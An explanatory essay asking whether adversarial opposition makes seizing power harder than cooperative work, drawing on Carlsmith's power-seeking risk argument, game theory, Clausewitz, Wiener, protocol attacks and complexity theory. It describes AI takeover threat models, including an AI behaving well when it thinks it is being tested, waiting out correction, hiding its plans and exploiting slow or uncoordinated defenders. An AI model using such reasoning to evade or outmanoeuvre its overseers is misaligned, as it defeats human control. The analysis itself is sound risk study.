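# Adversarial opposition as the distinguishing difficulty of acquiring power

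## The claim and its place in the argument about AI risk

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether an AI system could take power from people who do not want to give it up. One answer is that opposition makes this unusually hard. A plan to gain power usually has to succeed against people who notice it, change their behaviour to defeat it and retaliate, whereas most valuable work meets little such resistance. If this is right, AI systems could do years' worth of useful work before they could win a contest for power, and people could learn little about the danger from the systems' record at that work.

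Two three-year projects illustrate the contrast. In the first, a team develops a drug. The candidate molecule may fail to bind to its target, damage the liver or do no better than a placebo, and any of these can end the project. But these obstacles do not adapt to the team's plans. A test that gave a reliable result in March will give the same result in June, and almost everyone the team deals with, including the regulator, would be glad to see a drug that works.

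The other team sets out to take control of a company whose owners refuse to sell. It has technical problems too, such as raising money and valuing assets, but it also faces owners who watch its moves. They can issue new shares to dilute its stake, look for a friendlier buyer, hire investigators to find out who is funding the bid, sue, or bid for the attacker's own company. A tactic that worked once may fail the next time because the owners have seen it work and prepared for it. Since the team has to hide part of its plan, it cannot freely ask for advice or test the plan openly.

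*Power* here means control over resources, people or institutions that helps with a wide range of aims. Carlsmith (2021) used the word in much the same way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from Open Philanthropy. A *passive obstacle* is a difficulty, such as a hard proof or bad weather, that does not respond to the planner's aims. An *adaptive opponent* is an agent that observes what a planner does and changes its own behaviour to defeat the plan. *Cooperative work* is work that the other people involved want to succeed, or at least do not resist. Some cases fall between a passive obstacle and an adaptive opponent. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to an antibiotic without knowing that anyone is trying to kill them. Carlsmith considered pathogens and computer viruses closer to an opponent than nuclear contamination is, but still short of one, because they lack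 agency and intelligence.

A plan's *plan horizon* is its length from first step to result, measured in time or in dependent steps. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The drug and the takeover have the same plan horizon. A system with a time horizon of three years on cooperative work would finish about half of the drug-like projects of that length. The disagreement is about whether it would also win half of its three-year takeover battles.

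### The premises and how strongly to take them

The argument runs as follows:

1. Most useful tasks, including very long ones, meet mainly passive obstacles.
2. A bid for power over people who want to keep it meets adaptive opponents, who adjust to the plan, investigate it and retaliate.
3. Of two projects with the same plan horizon, the one that meets adaptive opponents is harder.
4. Therefore an AI system that succeeds at long useful tasks has not thereby shown that it can take power.

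The statements about useful work and bids for power describe tendencies, since firms that do useful work also have competitors and people sometimes hand over power without a fight. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which compares projects of equal length, so a quick coup could still be easier than a slow project to cure a disease. The conclusion is about evidence, so a system might be quite able to take power even if nothing in its record would show it.

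How reassuring this claim is depends on how strongly "harder" is read. The weakest reading is that opposition makes projects harder on average. That allows for exceptions, since a takeover bid against an inattentive board may well be easier than developing a drug for Alzheimer's disease. It supports caution about inferring that an AI able to do useful work could also gain power, but gives no estimate of how much harder gaining power would be.

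A stronger reading is that opposition multiplies the difficulty by a factor that grows with the length of the plan. The growth matters because opposition would then delay longer projects more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose first that a contested project is always as hard as a cooperative one four times as long. A three-year takeover then requires the ability to complete a twelve-year cooperative project. If time horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, that ability arrives two doublings after the ability to do three-year cooperative work, and the delay is the same for contested projects of every length. If the factor instead rises from 2 for a one-month project to 32 for a three-year one, the delay is one doubling for the one-month project and five for the three-year one.

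The strongest reading is that no such multiple exists, because a contest with opponents is a different kind of problem, or draws on abilities that cooperative work never exercises. This reading is not quite as reassuring as it sounds. If the two abilities are separate, a system's record of useful work is no evidence for or against its ability to beat opponents, and it could acquire that ability early. Chess programs, for example, could beat every human player long before any program could write a decent business letter.

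### Distant goals and determined opponents

The 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It responds to the scenario in which humanity loses control to an AI system with long-term goals of its own. Barak and Edelman distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits once it is finished, such as software or a bridge design, from strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until they have run their course. They accept, for the sake of argument, that developers will one day build a system that plans over years, but doubt that it would have much of an advantage.

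Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the distant future is unpredictable. An elaborate weather model beats a simple rule by a wide margin a few days ahead, but its advantage shrinks for later dates and eventually disappears. They expected the same pattern in business and politics, where outcomes depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. Additional intelligence would therefore bring diminishing returns as forecasts reach further ahead.

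Barak and Edelman also argued that a scheming AI would face humans equipped with short-horizon AI, which those humans could use, for example, to write more secure software or to watch other AI systems. They therefore proposed comparing two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other staffed entirely by AI. They thought an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive, because people can test what an engineer produces. If an AI chief executive's strategy really lay beyond human understanding, the board would have to follow it blindly, as if trusting a chess program that gives up its queen for reasons only an enormous tree of moves and replies can explain. Barak and Edelman doubted that such strategies work in a world with so much chance in it, and that a sensible board would agree to follow them.

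For evidence they turned to people. They reproduced cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance examinations, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to the men's later occupations:

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Parliamentarians | 6.4 | 0.7 |
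| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

The heads of the largest firms earned about three times as much as the doctors (1,926,000 against 640,000 Swedish kronor a year) but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argued that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the distribution, about three standard deviations above average, and that they plainly do not.

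The table is suggestive but weak evidence. It shows whom voters and boards choose, not how much a cleverer leader would achieve. Barak and Edelman granted that firms might do better with cleverer chief executives, though they found this hard to reconcile with the salaries that firms already pay. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, which would be surprising if more intelligence no longer helped. The table also cannot separate the effect of a long horizon from that of opposition, since politicians and the lawyers who argue in court both have rivals.

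The essay does not state the whole adversarial claim, because it divides goals into short-term and long-term, and both kinds can involve opponents. Barak and Edelman counted winning a game of chess as a short-term goal, although the entire difficulty of chess is the other player. They counted a plan to raise a country's output over a generation as long-term, although hardly anyone would try to stop it. In their main argument, they treated other people mainly as a source of noise. They came closest to discussing resistance in their point about humans with AI tools and in a footnote listing what a takeover might involve, including political campaigns in several countries and undetected laboratories.

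Barak and Edelman narrowed an idea from an earlier book in the same way. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed skills that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. One was strategizing, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the chapter, describes as the skill of "achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition". Barak and Edelman described it as making long-term plans to achieve distant goals, leaving out the need to overcome opposition.

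The arguments from long horizons and from opposition both make takeover look hard, but they have different weaknesses. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that science has very long programmes too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before it was obvious that the outline would be useful, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Anyone who argues from long horizons has to explain why that sort of work is within reach. The example poses no such problem for the argument from opposition, because nobody was trying to stop the proof. Unpredictability is also mostly a problem for elaborate plans. A power-seeker who takes each opportunity as it comes does not need to see ten years ahead, so much of Barak and Edelman's objection does not apply, but opponents can still respond to each step.

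### Which side has the adversary

In the literature on AI risk, the word "adversarial" more often refers to the opposite worry. Carlsmith argued in six steps that (1) AI systems of a certain kind will become feasible by 2070; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than attractive ones that do; (4) some systems will seek power in these ways; (5) this will scale up until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power; and (6) the result will be an existential catastrophe. He put the probability that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. The systems he had in mind combine *agentic planning* (they make and carry out plans based on a model of the world), *strategic awareness* (the model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over humans) and *advanced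 capability* (they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world).

On one account, adaptive opponents make power hard to acquire. In this argument, humans are the ones facing such an opponent, which makes it hard for them to prevent an AI system from acquiring power. Carlsmith observed that leaked radiation is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. An AI system with its own objectives might work against the people correcting it, for instance by behaving well whenever it judges that they are testing it. Few engineers have dealt with anything like this, and he thought computer security was the closest comparison.

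Both accounts can be true of a single conflict, since each side is the other's adaptive opponent. Who loses also depends on which side has more resources, which has to hide, and which can survive its mistakes. Carlsmith was pessimistic about mistakes, because a bridge that falls does limited damage, while a system that has begun to gain power may become harder to stop. But he also expected weak systems to try to gain power too early and get caught, which would warn everyone else. He expected fewer such warnings from more capable systems, because they could foresee the correction and wait.

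The claim about opposition bears most directly on the step from AI systems seeking power to humanity losing it, and Carlsmith conceded a good deal to the claim there. He wrote that success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's own capability, and that defenders would by then have better means of detection than in 2021, including AI systems. He also noted that secrecy matters because power-seeking becomes harder once humans detect it, and that large undertakings such as manufacturing are hard to conceal. The claim counts against his definition of advanced capability. His list of relevant tasks includes scientific research and engineering alongside political strategy, hacking and manipulation, so a system could qualify by excelling at work that nobody resists. Carlsmith acknowledged that this threshold was loose and included systems that might pose little threat.

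In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) described an AI system's potential to act on its own in the world along five dimensions: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence over time and strategic competence. They defined strategic competence as the ability to anticipate how other agents will respond, allocate resources, and revise a plan when its first steps fail, and they distinguished it from the ability to solve technical problems. They also argued that anyone who describes an AI system outmanoeuvring the humans and institutions that resist it has to explain why the system would be able to do so, as the adversarial claim would also require.

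Sienicki and Sienicki also limited the point to deliberate bids for power by an AI system. A lack of strategic competence would protect people against such a bid, but not against an error with large consequences, which needs no planning against anybody, or against misuse, where a person can supply the strategy. They allowed that strategic and technical ability may overlap, and they wrote their five dimensions into a formula without giving it a definite form or any weights. Their argument is a reason to assess the two abilities separately, but it does not favour any of the three readings of "harder" in the claim that opposition makes gaining power harder.

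## Planning against an opponent and planning against chance

The drug developers and the takeover team both work under uncertainty, but the takeover team also has to consider what other people will do to stop it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern drew a related contrast near the start of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory. They imagined Robinson Crusoe, alone, trying to get as much satisfaction as he can from a given set of goods. This is an ordinary maximum problem, in which he has to find the values of the variables he controls that give the best result. The calculation may be long, but it is not difficult in principle. Crusoe does not control the weather, but he can estimate how often it rains and allow for that.

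Someone who trades with other people also wants the best possible result, but it depends partly on variables controlled by those people, who want the best results for themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that a trader cannot use statistics to handle other people's choices the way Crusoe does with the weather, because those choices are as deliberate as his own. In their view, the trader faces several people's conflicting maximum problems, which nobody can solve separately, rather than a single maximum problem.

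This contrast is between nature and people, and most people in an exchange economy are not enemies. A miller and a baker each have to guess what the other will do, although both want the sale to go through. Any large cooperative project involves such guesses. With opposition, the other people also gain if the plan fails. The contrast therefore does not by itself support the strongest reading of "harder", on which contests with opponents are a different kind of problem.

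### Opponents in war, science and computer security

More than a century earlier, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz drew a distinction in *On War* that fits the claim about power better. In his account, a craftsman works on dead matter and an artist works on the minds and feelings of an audience, which are alive but yield to the work. War, by contrast, is directed "against a living and reacting force". The people involved in cooperative work are roughly in the position of the artist's audience.

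Clausewitz used this distinction against the military theorists of his time. Some of them had reduced war to bringing superior numbers to the right place at the right moment, others to feeding the troops, and one to the angle between an army and its base. Clausewitz complained that such theories "only pay regard to activity on one side". He listed the enemy's reaction separately from the poor information that every commander has. Better scouts help a general, as better measurements help a drug developer, but the enemy still responds to what the general does, and this "opposes anything like a regular plan". Clausewitz still thought theory was useful, though more for conducting a battle than for deciding what to use the battle for, and he thought the difficulties were greatest for the commander-in-chief. He compared war to business competition and state policy, where opponents also react.

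The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the same difference as one between two devils in *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (first published in 1950 and later revised). Their names come from a theological dispute in which the Manichaeans held that evil is a power in its own right and Augustine held that it is only the absence of good. Wiener's Augustinian devil is the disorder that scientists try to understand. It may be very hard to understand, but it does not change its behaviour to confuse them once they have succeeded. The Manichaean devil "will use any trick of craftiness or dissimulation" to win. He keeps his policy secret and changes it as soon as he notices someone beginning to work it out.

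Wiener concluded from this that what physicists achieve depends on their best moments, because they can repeat an experiment as often as they like without nature learning their methods. A chess player who makes one mistake may lose to an alert opponent, and is therefore "governed more by his worst moments than by his best moments". Wiener used himself as an example, because he had done good work in science but carelessness kept spoiling his chess. He also thought that scientists are easy to deceive in war and politics because they are used to studying nature, which does not try to deceive them.

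If Wiener was right, a record of brilliant but uneven work is poor evidence of how someone would do against opponents. But he made the contrast too sharp. A surgeon can lose a patient through one mistake without facing an opponent, and the winners of many wars blundered repeatedly, though less often than their enemies. The difference is that an opponent searches for mistakes, while a passive obstacle exposes them only by chance.

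Computer security shows that such a search can defeat even a very short plan. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) examined cryptographic protocols, which are exchanges of perhaps two to five messages that computers use to establish each other's identity or agree on a secret key. Experts kept getting these protocols wrong despite their small size, because an opponent may control the network and alter messages at will. Such a network may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2001), the security specialist Bruce Schneier contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", on which things go wrong at random. Engineers had learned to build programs that withstand random faults, but he considered security a different sort of programming.

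One of Anderson and Needham's examples was a protocol that Needham himself had published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. It has three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them.
2. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, which is supposed to prove that she is Alice, since nobody else could have read it.

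The computer scientist Gavin Lowe found a flaw in an authentication protocol that a dishonest person, Charlie, can exploit when Alice starts a conversation with him. Charlie re-encrypts her opening message for Bob and poses as Alice. He cannot read Bob's reply, but he passes it on to Alice, who thinks Charlie wrote it and sends him the number inside. Charlie forwards the number to Bob, who is now convinced that he is talking to Alice. Random faults would hardly ever produce this sequence. Putting both parties' names in the messages fixes the problem, but nobody pointed out the flaw for seventeen years. A flaw in another protocol, by Denning and Sacco, went unnoticed for twelve.

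These cases show that an opponent can make even a three-message plan hard to get right. But the people who struggled here were the defenders, who had to publish their full plan for attackers to study at leisure, whereas someone seeking power can often hide the plan and look for the defenders' mistakes. The long delays also show that real opponents miss openings. Anderson and Needham cited surveys of banks and utility meters in which most actual security failures came from people exploiting ordinary blunders. In one British fraud, a thief put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew the victim's money with his own PIN, because the bank's cash machines never checked that the PIN belonged to the account.

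A planner can sometimes rule out an opponent's success altogether. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Lawrence Paulson, 2022) explains that a protocol, viewed at a high enough level, resembles an abstract program, so people can verify it without considering the low-level details. A proof can then cover every message that an attacker of a stated kind could send. This works because people can list the attacker's possible moves in advance, which nobody could do for the owners of a company or the citizens of a country.

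### Two routes and one guard

A small example shows how an opponent changes the calculation, and by how much. A planner has to choose between two routes, A and B, and exactly one of them has a guard. The planner's chances of success are:

| | Guard on A | Guard on B |
|---|---|---|
| Planner takes A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Planner takes B | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Suppose first that chance puts the guard on each route half the time. The planner should then compare the routes' *expected values*, the averages of their possible results weighted by probability. For A this is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.9, or 0.55, and for B it is 0.35. The planner takes A, and could announce this in advance without losing anything.

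If an opponent places the guard and can foresee the planner's choice, the guard will always be in the way, so A succeeds with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.1. The *max-min value* is the best result the planner can guarantee whatever the opponent does. It is 0.2 for a planner who makes a fixed choice.

The planner can do better with a *mixed strategy*, which gives each option a probability and leaves the choice to a random draw. The opponent may know the probabilities but does not know the result of the draw. If the planner takes A with probability *p*, the chance of success is

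- 0.2*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.4*p* when the guard is on A;
- 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p* when the guard is on B.

A higher *p* helps if the guard is on B and hurts if the guard is on A, so the guarantee is highest where the two expressions are equal. They are equal at *p* = 5/12, where both are about 0.43. With any other *p*, the opponent could hold the planner below 0.43 by choosing which route to guard. The planner takes the better route less than half the time because the opponent has most reason to guard it. By the same calculation, the opponent should guard A two-thirds of the time, which holds the planner to about 0.43 on either route.

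Compared with a guard placed by a coin toss, an opponent therefore lowers the planner's chance of success by 12 percentage points if the planner's draw stays secret and by 35 points if the opponent foresees the choice. The 23-point difference is the effect of being predictable. The opponent also benefits from secrecy. If the planner can see the guard before choosing, the opponent does best to guard A, and the planner takes B and succeeds with probability 0.6.

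Secrecy often fails only some of the time. Suppose there is a probability *s* that the opponent discovers the result of the draw in time to move the guard. The planner's mixed strategy succeeds with probability 0.43 if the result stays secret but only 0.14 if it leaks, because the draw often picks the worse route. Each increase of ten percentage points in *s* therefore lowers the planner's chance of success by about three percentage points. Once *s* passes 0.8, the planner does better to take A openly.

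The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a random choice protects a player only if the opponent cannot discover how the player chooses, any record of the choice, or any preparations it requires. A poker player can easily hide all three, but a takeover team has trouble doing so because one route may require borrowing a large sum and another may require lining up shareholders, and the owners can watch for both. The team could hide its choice by preparing for both routes, but it would then have to pay for both.

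The example supports the view that opposition is a difference of degree, at least for a single choice. The planner needs new methods against an opponent, since randomising and hiding the choice would be pointless against a guard placed by chance. But the planner's chance of success is still a probability that can be compared with others. An opponent who plays perfectly is no worse for the planner than a chance process that puts the guard on A two-thirds of the time. With different invented numbers, the gap between facing an opponent and facing chance could be much larger or smaller, and a one-choice example cannot show whether it grows with the length of a plan.

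### Learning from experience

A planner who does not know the odds can try both routes and keep a record. Many AI systems learn in a similar way, through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that bring rewards. Programmers who train such a system among other agents often treat those agents as part of its environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains when this is justified. If the other agents keep to fixed rules, the program faces a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation and the action taken. If the other agents are also learning, those chances shift as they learn, and the justification fails.

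The two routes show how much harm the mistake can do. Suppose the opponent guards A only one day in four, out of habit. Route A then succeeds 72.5% of the time and B 22.5%. After a hundred attempts on each route, A clearly has the better record, and if the habit never changes, the planner can rely on that record indefinitely. But suppose the opponent has been keeping a record too, and now leaves the guard on A for good. A's success rate drops to 20%, while B's rises to 60%, three times as high. If the planner keeps taking the route with the better overall average, it will make about 2,000 more attempts on A before A's average falls to the 22.5% on record for B.

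A planner who gives more weight to recent results would notice the change much sooner, but an opponent can exploit that too, for instance by leaving A open a few times to lure the planner back. Game theorists have learning rules, called no-regret rules, that protect against this. Over many rounds, a learner who follows one does almost as well as if it had always taken whichever single route turned out better, which in this example means a success rate of at least about 43%. But a person planning a coup does not get the hundreds of attempts this protection needs to build up.

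Learning may also fail to lead players to stable strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own. Garrido-Merchán cited, as a limit of learning, proofs that "uncoupled" learning rules, in which each player adjusts without using the others' payoffs, cannot guarantee that play reaches such an equilibrium. The players may instead keep adjusting to each other.

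How much this matters depends on how fast the opponent learns. A company that reviews its defences once a year is practically a fixed opponent during a week-long attack, so what the attackers learn at the start will still be true at the end. Over three years, the same company might change its defences several times. This is one reason to expect opposition to add more difficulty to long projects than to short ones, as the stronger reading of "harder" requires. The effect depends on the opponent noticing something worth responding to.

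### When the opponent is not the worst possible one

A max-min value describes what a planner can achieve against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Schelling warned that a theory built on rational behaviour may turn out to be "either a good approximation of reality or a caricature". In the two-route example, the safe mixed strategy succeeds with probability 0.43 wherever the guard stands, so the planner gains nothing when the opponent is incompetent. Suppose the guard normally stands on B, and the opponent finds out about an attempt on A and moves the guard in time with probability *r*. Taking A then succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.7*r*, which beats the safe strategy whenever *r* is below two-thirds. If *r* is 0.25, the planner succeeds 72.5% of the time.

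An estimate of the defenders' safety based on the max-min value will therefore tend to be too high. Relying on a slow opponent is risky for the planner, since an alert one lowers the chance to 0.2. Worst-case planning also applies outside contests. Garrido-Merchán matched the max-min value with robust control, a branch of engineering that designs systems to cope with the worst disturbance within stated limits. An engineer, for example, may plan for the worst possible gust of wind without assuming that an opponent controls it.

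The opponent in a struggle for power is also seldom one person, so resistance usually requires coordination. Schelling discussed a similar difficulty in mobs. The members of a mob have to act at the same moment, because anyone who moves alone is in danger, and the authorities try to prevent them from acting together by removing the leaders. An incident that everyone notices can replace a leader, because each person then expects the others to act too. People who want to resist a seizure of power face much the same problem. If they cannot communicate, or if the seizure proceeds in steps too small to serve as a signal, most of them may be willing to resist and still do nothing.

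The two-route example is also a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so it leaves out any interest that the two sides share. Schelling thought that such pure conflict "is a special case", which would occur in a war of extermination but otherwise not even in war. He placed it at one end of a scale, with games like charades at the other, where the players all want the same result and only have to understand each other. Most real conflicts lie in between, and he called them mixed-motive games. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, his later note about the book, gives strikes, price wars, blackmail and manoeuvring in a bureaucracy as examples of conflicts that are not zero-sum. People have used all of these to gain power.

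Schelling illustrated the scale with Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who are on separate trains and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins by getting off where Holmes does and Holmes wins by avoiding him, they are in pure conflict, and each wants to be unpredictable. If both gain by meeting, they want to be as predictable as possible. In the mixed version, both gain by meeting, but each prefers a different station. Holmes might do best to let Moriarty know that he will get off only at his own preferred station. Being predictable, which lost the planner 23 points in the two-route example, can be an advantage when the two sides have something to gain from each other.

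Opponents can be easier to deal with than nature for the same reason. A drug developer can't use payment or persuasion to change how a molecule binds, but the takeover team can offer the owners a higher price, convince them that the company will do better under new management, or bluff about how many shares it already controls. Schelling noted that a conflict is no longer pure once one side can threaten damage or offer compensation to make the other give way. If the owners accept, they stop resisting, and the rest of the takeover becomes something like cooperation.

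This weakens the claim that adaptive opponents always make a project harder, but it is still hard to infer one ability from another. Developing drugs gives a team little practice in bluffing or in judging what a hostile owner would accept. Offers and threats also reveal information. The owners learn from an offer that someone wants the company and roughly how much that buyer values it. Schelling described the same dilemma for weapons. A country may have to demonstrate a new weapon before its enemy will believe the threat to use it, but the demonstration may help the enemy prepare a defence.

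## Whether an opponent makes planning computationally harder

Computer scientists test whether problems differ in kind by sorting them into *complexity classes*, based on how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows as the problems get larger. Planning against an opponent belongs to a higher class than planning against chance for some pairs of problems, but not all, so the strongest reading of "harder" has only partial mathematical support. In other cases, chance alone makes planning just as hard, and some cooperative planning is harder than a game against an opponent whose moves are all visible.

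### Complexity classes

In this field, a *problem* is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, such as whether White can force a win, asked of every position on boards of every size. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), describe the main classes:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
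- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes longer. An example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, where adding a little to the size can double the number of steps.
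- NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P. A computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long.

Each class contains all those listed before it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, which makes it at least as hard as any of them.

Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any EXP-complete or NEXP-complete problem. Nobody has proved that P, NP and PSPACE differ, although most researchers believe that P and NP do. AI systems have settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics and computer science in 2026, but not P versus NP, as Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). It is therefore still a conjecture that a PSPACE-complete planning problem is harder than one in P.

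### A plan for every reply

Suppose a planner has six moves to make. If nothing happens between them, the question is whether some sequence of moves works. Anyone can check a proposed sequence by going through it move by move.

If an opponent replies after each move, the question becomes whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that, for every reply, there is a third move, and so on to the end. A list of six actions no longer answers it. The planner needs a *contingent plan*, which states what to do after each possible reply. If every move can meet ten replies, the plan has to specify one first move, ten second moves, a hundred third moves and so on:

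1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 actions.

Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general formula for the number of cases, which is (*kⁿ* − 1)/(*k* − 1) for *n* moves with *k* possible observations after each. With ten possible replies to each of twelve moves, there are more than 111 billion cases.

The formula does not depend on where the observations come from. A drug developer who runs a series of experiments, each with ten possible results, also needs 111,111 instructions to cover every case over six moves. The plan is this long because the planner has to react to events, whether or not an opponent chose them.

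An opponent changes which parts of the plan the planner can leave out. Suppose each experiment has ten possible results, two of which account for 95% of cases. A six-move plan covering only those two needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 actions. Five results fall between the six moves, so events will stay within the plan about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). An opponent who knew about such a plan would choose one of the eight replies it leaves out. But opponents also have aims, which lets the planner ignore other branches. A chess player seldom prepares for the opponent to give away a queen for nothing, whereas an experiment can produce a result that is bad for everybody.

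A computer can answer the question about replies without storing all 111,111 actions. It follows one line of play to the end, notes who won, goes back a step and tries the next reply, reusing the same memory. The time still grows exponentially, but the memory does not, so the problem is in PSPACE. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes a much stronger result, which Chandra and colleagues proved for games in which two players take turns for a polynomial number of moves, both see everything, and a referee can quickly work out who won. The problems that can be expressed as such games are exactly the problems in PSPACE.

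### Games against nature

In *Games Against Nature* (1985), Christos Papadimitriou replaced the opponent with coin tosses. The planner's moves alternate with random ones, and the question is whether the planner can win with probability at least one half. As Feigenbaum recounts, Papadimitriou proved that these games also express exactly the problems in PSPACE. By this measure, planning is as hard against chance as against an opponent who plays perfectly.

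In one of Papadimitriou's examples, a traveller must cross a network whose links fail at random, with probabilities that depend on the traveller's current location. Deciding whether some strategy gets the traveller across with probability at least one half is PSPACE-complete, even though no opponent is trying to stop the journey.

Generalized geography allows a closer comparison because researchers have studied it with both adversarial and random opponents. In this game, two players take turns moving a marker along one-way links between points. They may use each link only once, and the first player who cannot move loses. Deciding who can force a win is PSPACE-complete. Condon and colleagues studied a version in which one player chooses links at random and the other tries to make the game last as long as possible. They showed that even roughly estimating how long the game will last is, in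 the worst case, as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

Planning against chance does not, in general, become easier when the planner needs only an approximate answer. The results that Feigenbaum surveyed include a game against nature, played on logical formulas, in which it is PSPACE-hard to tell a certain win from an almost certain loss.

These results count against the idea that only contests require contingent planning. An AI system that has completed long projects full of surprises has shown some of the planning ability that a takeover needs. Its record is weaker evidence of how well it would cope with an opponent searching for a contingency it had overlooked.

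### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison between planning against chance and planning against an opponent has to hold other things equal, including how much the planner can see and how the problem is written down. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a list of all its positions would be too long to write down. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of the list may therefore take time exponential in the length of the rules.

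The table combines complexity results from Garrido-Merchán's survey, the usual classes for puzzles and two-player games from *Playing Games with Algorithms*, and the results on nature and on teams. A "listed" description includes every possible situation, and a "compact" one includes only the rules.

| Problem | What the planner faces | Assumptions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observed decision problem | Chance | Listed | P-complete |
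| Turn-based stochastic game | Chance and an opponent | Listed; everything visible; no fixed length | In both NP and coNP; quasipolynomial algorithm since October 2026 |
| Puzzle of bounded length | Neither | Compact; everything visible | NP-complete |
| Game against nature of bounded length | Chance | Compact; everything visible | PSPACE-complete |
| Two-player game of bounded length | An opponent | Compact; everything visible | PSPACE-complete |
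| Puzzle of unbounded length | Neither | Compact; everything visible | PSPACE-complete |
| Two-player game of unbounded length | An opponent | Compact; everything visible | EXP-complete |
| Partially observed decision problem | Chance | Listed; partly hidden; fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Cooperative team with separate information | Chance | Listed; two or more members; fewer steps than situations | NEXP-complete |
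| Competing teams with separate information | Chance and opponents | Listed; equal teams of two or more; number of steps limited by the size of the description | Complete for NEXP with an NP oracle |

When the rules are compact, adding an opponent to a puzzle raises its complexity class from NP to PSPACE if the game's length is bounded, and from PSPACE to EXP if it is not. The unbounded games most strongly support the claim that opposition is different in kind, because they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. But puzzles contain no uncertainty, so bounded games should instead be compared with games against nature, in which chance replaces the opponent. Those games are also PSPACE-complete, so replacing chance with an opponent does not raise the complexity class.

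When the possible situations are listed and the number of steps is fixed, a planner who sees everything can work backwards. It finds the best action for each situation at the last step, uses those results to find the best actions at the step before, and so on back to the start. The planner averages over the possible outcomes if chance determines what happens next and takes the worst one if an opponent does, but the arithmetic takes about as long either way. Working backwards can also shorten the plan. With ten possible outcomes at each step, a six-step plan that gives an instruction for every history needs 111,111 instructions. If different histories lead to the same situations, and there are never more than fifty situations at any step, the plan needs at most 300.

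Games with no fixed end are harder because they have no last step to work back from. If the planner faces only chance, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, still solves the problem in polynomial time. This was known before OpenAI found an improved method, which Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* If the planner takes turns with an opponent, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Garrido-Merchán lists such games in both NP and coNP, which means that a computer can quickly check a proof of either a "yes" or a "no" answer.

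That entry leaves out an advance from October 2026. In *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026), Soleymani and Farina showed how to solve turn-based stochastic games in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the game's size but far more slowly than exponential time. At about the same time, OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for several related games, as part of a collection that Fortnow described in *Open No More* (2026). The known gap in difficulty between planning against chance and planning against a turn-taking opponent is now much smaller, and a polynomial-time algorithm would close it. For games in which both sides move at once, *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) gives a polynomial-time procedure for checking evidence about a game's value. Garrido-Merchán's table lists only PSPACE for these games.

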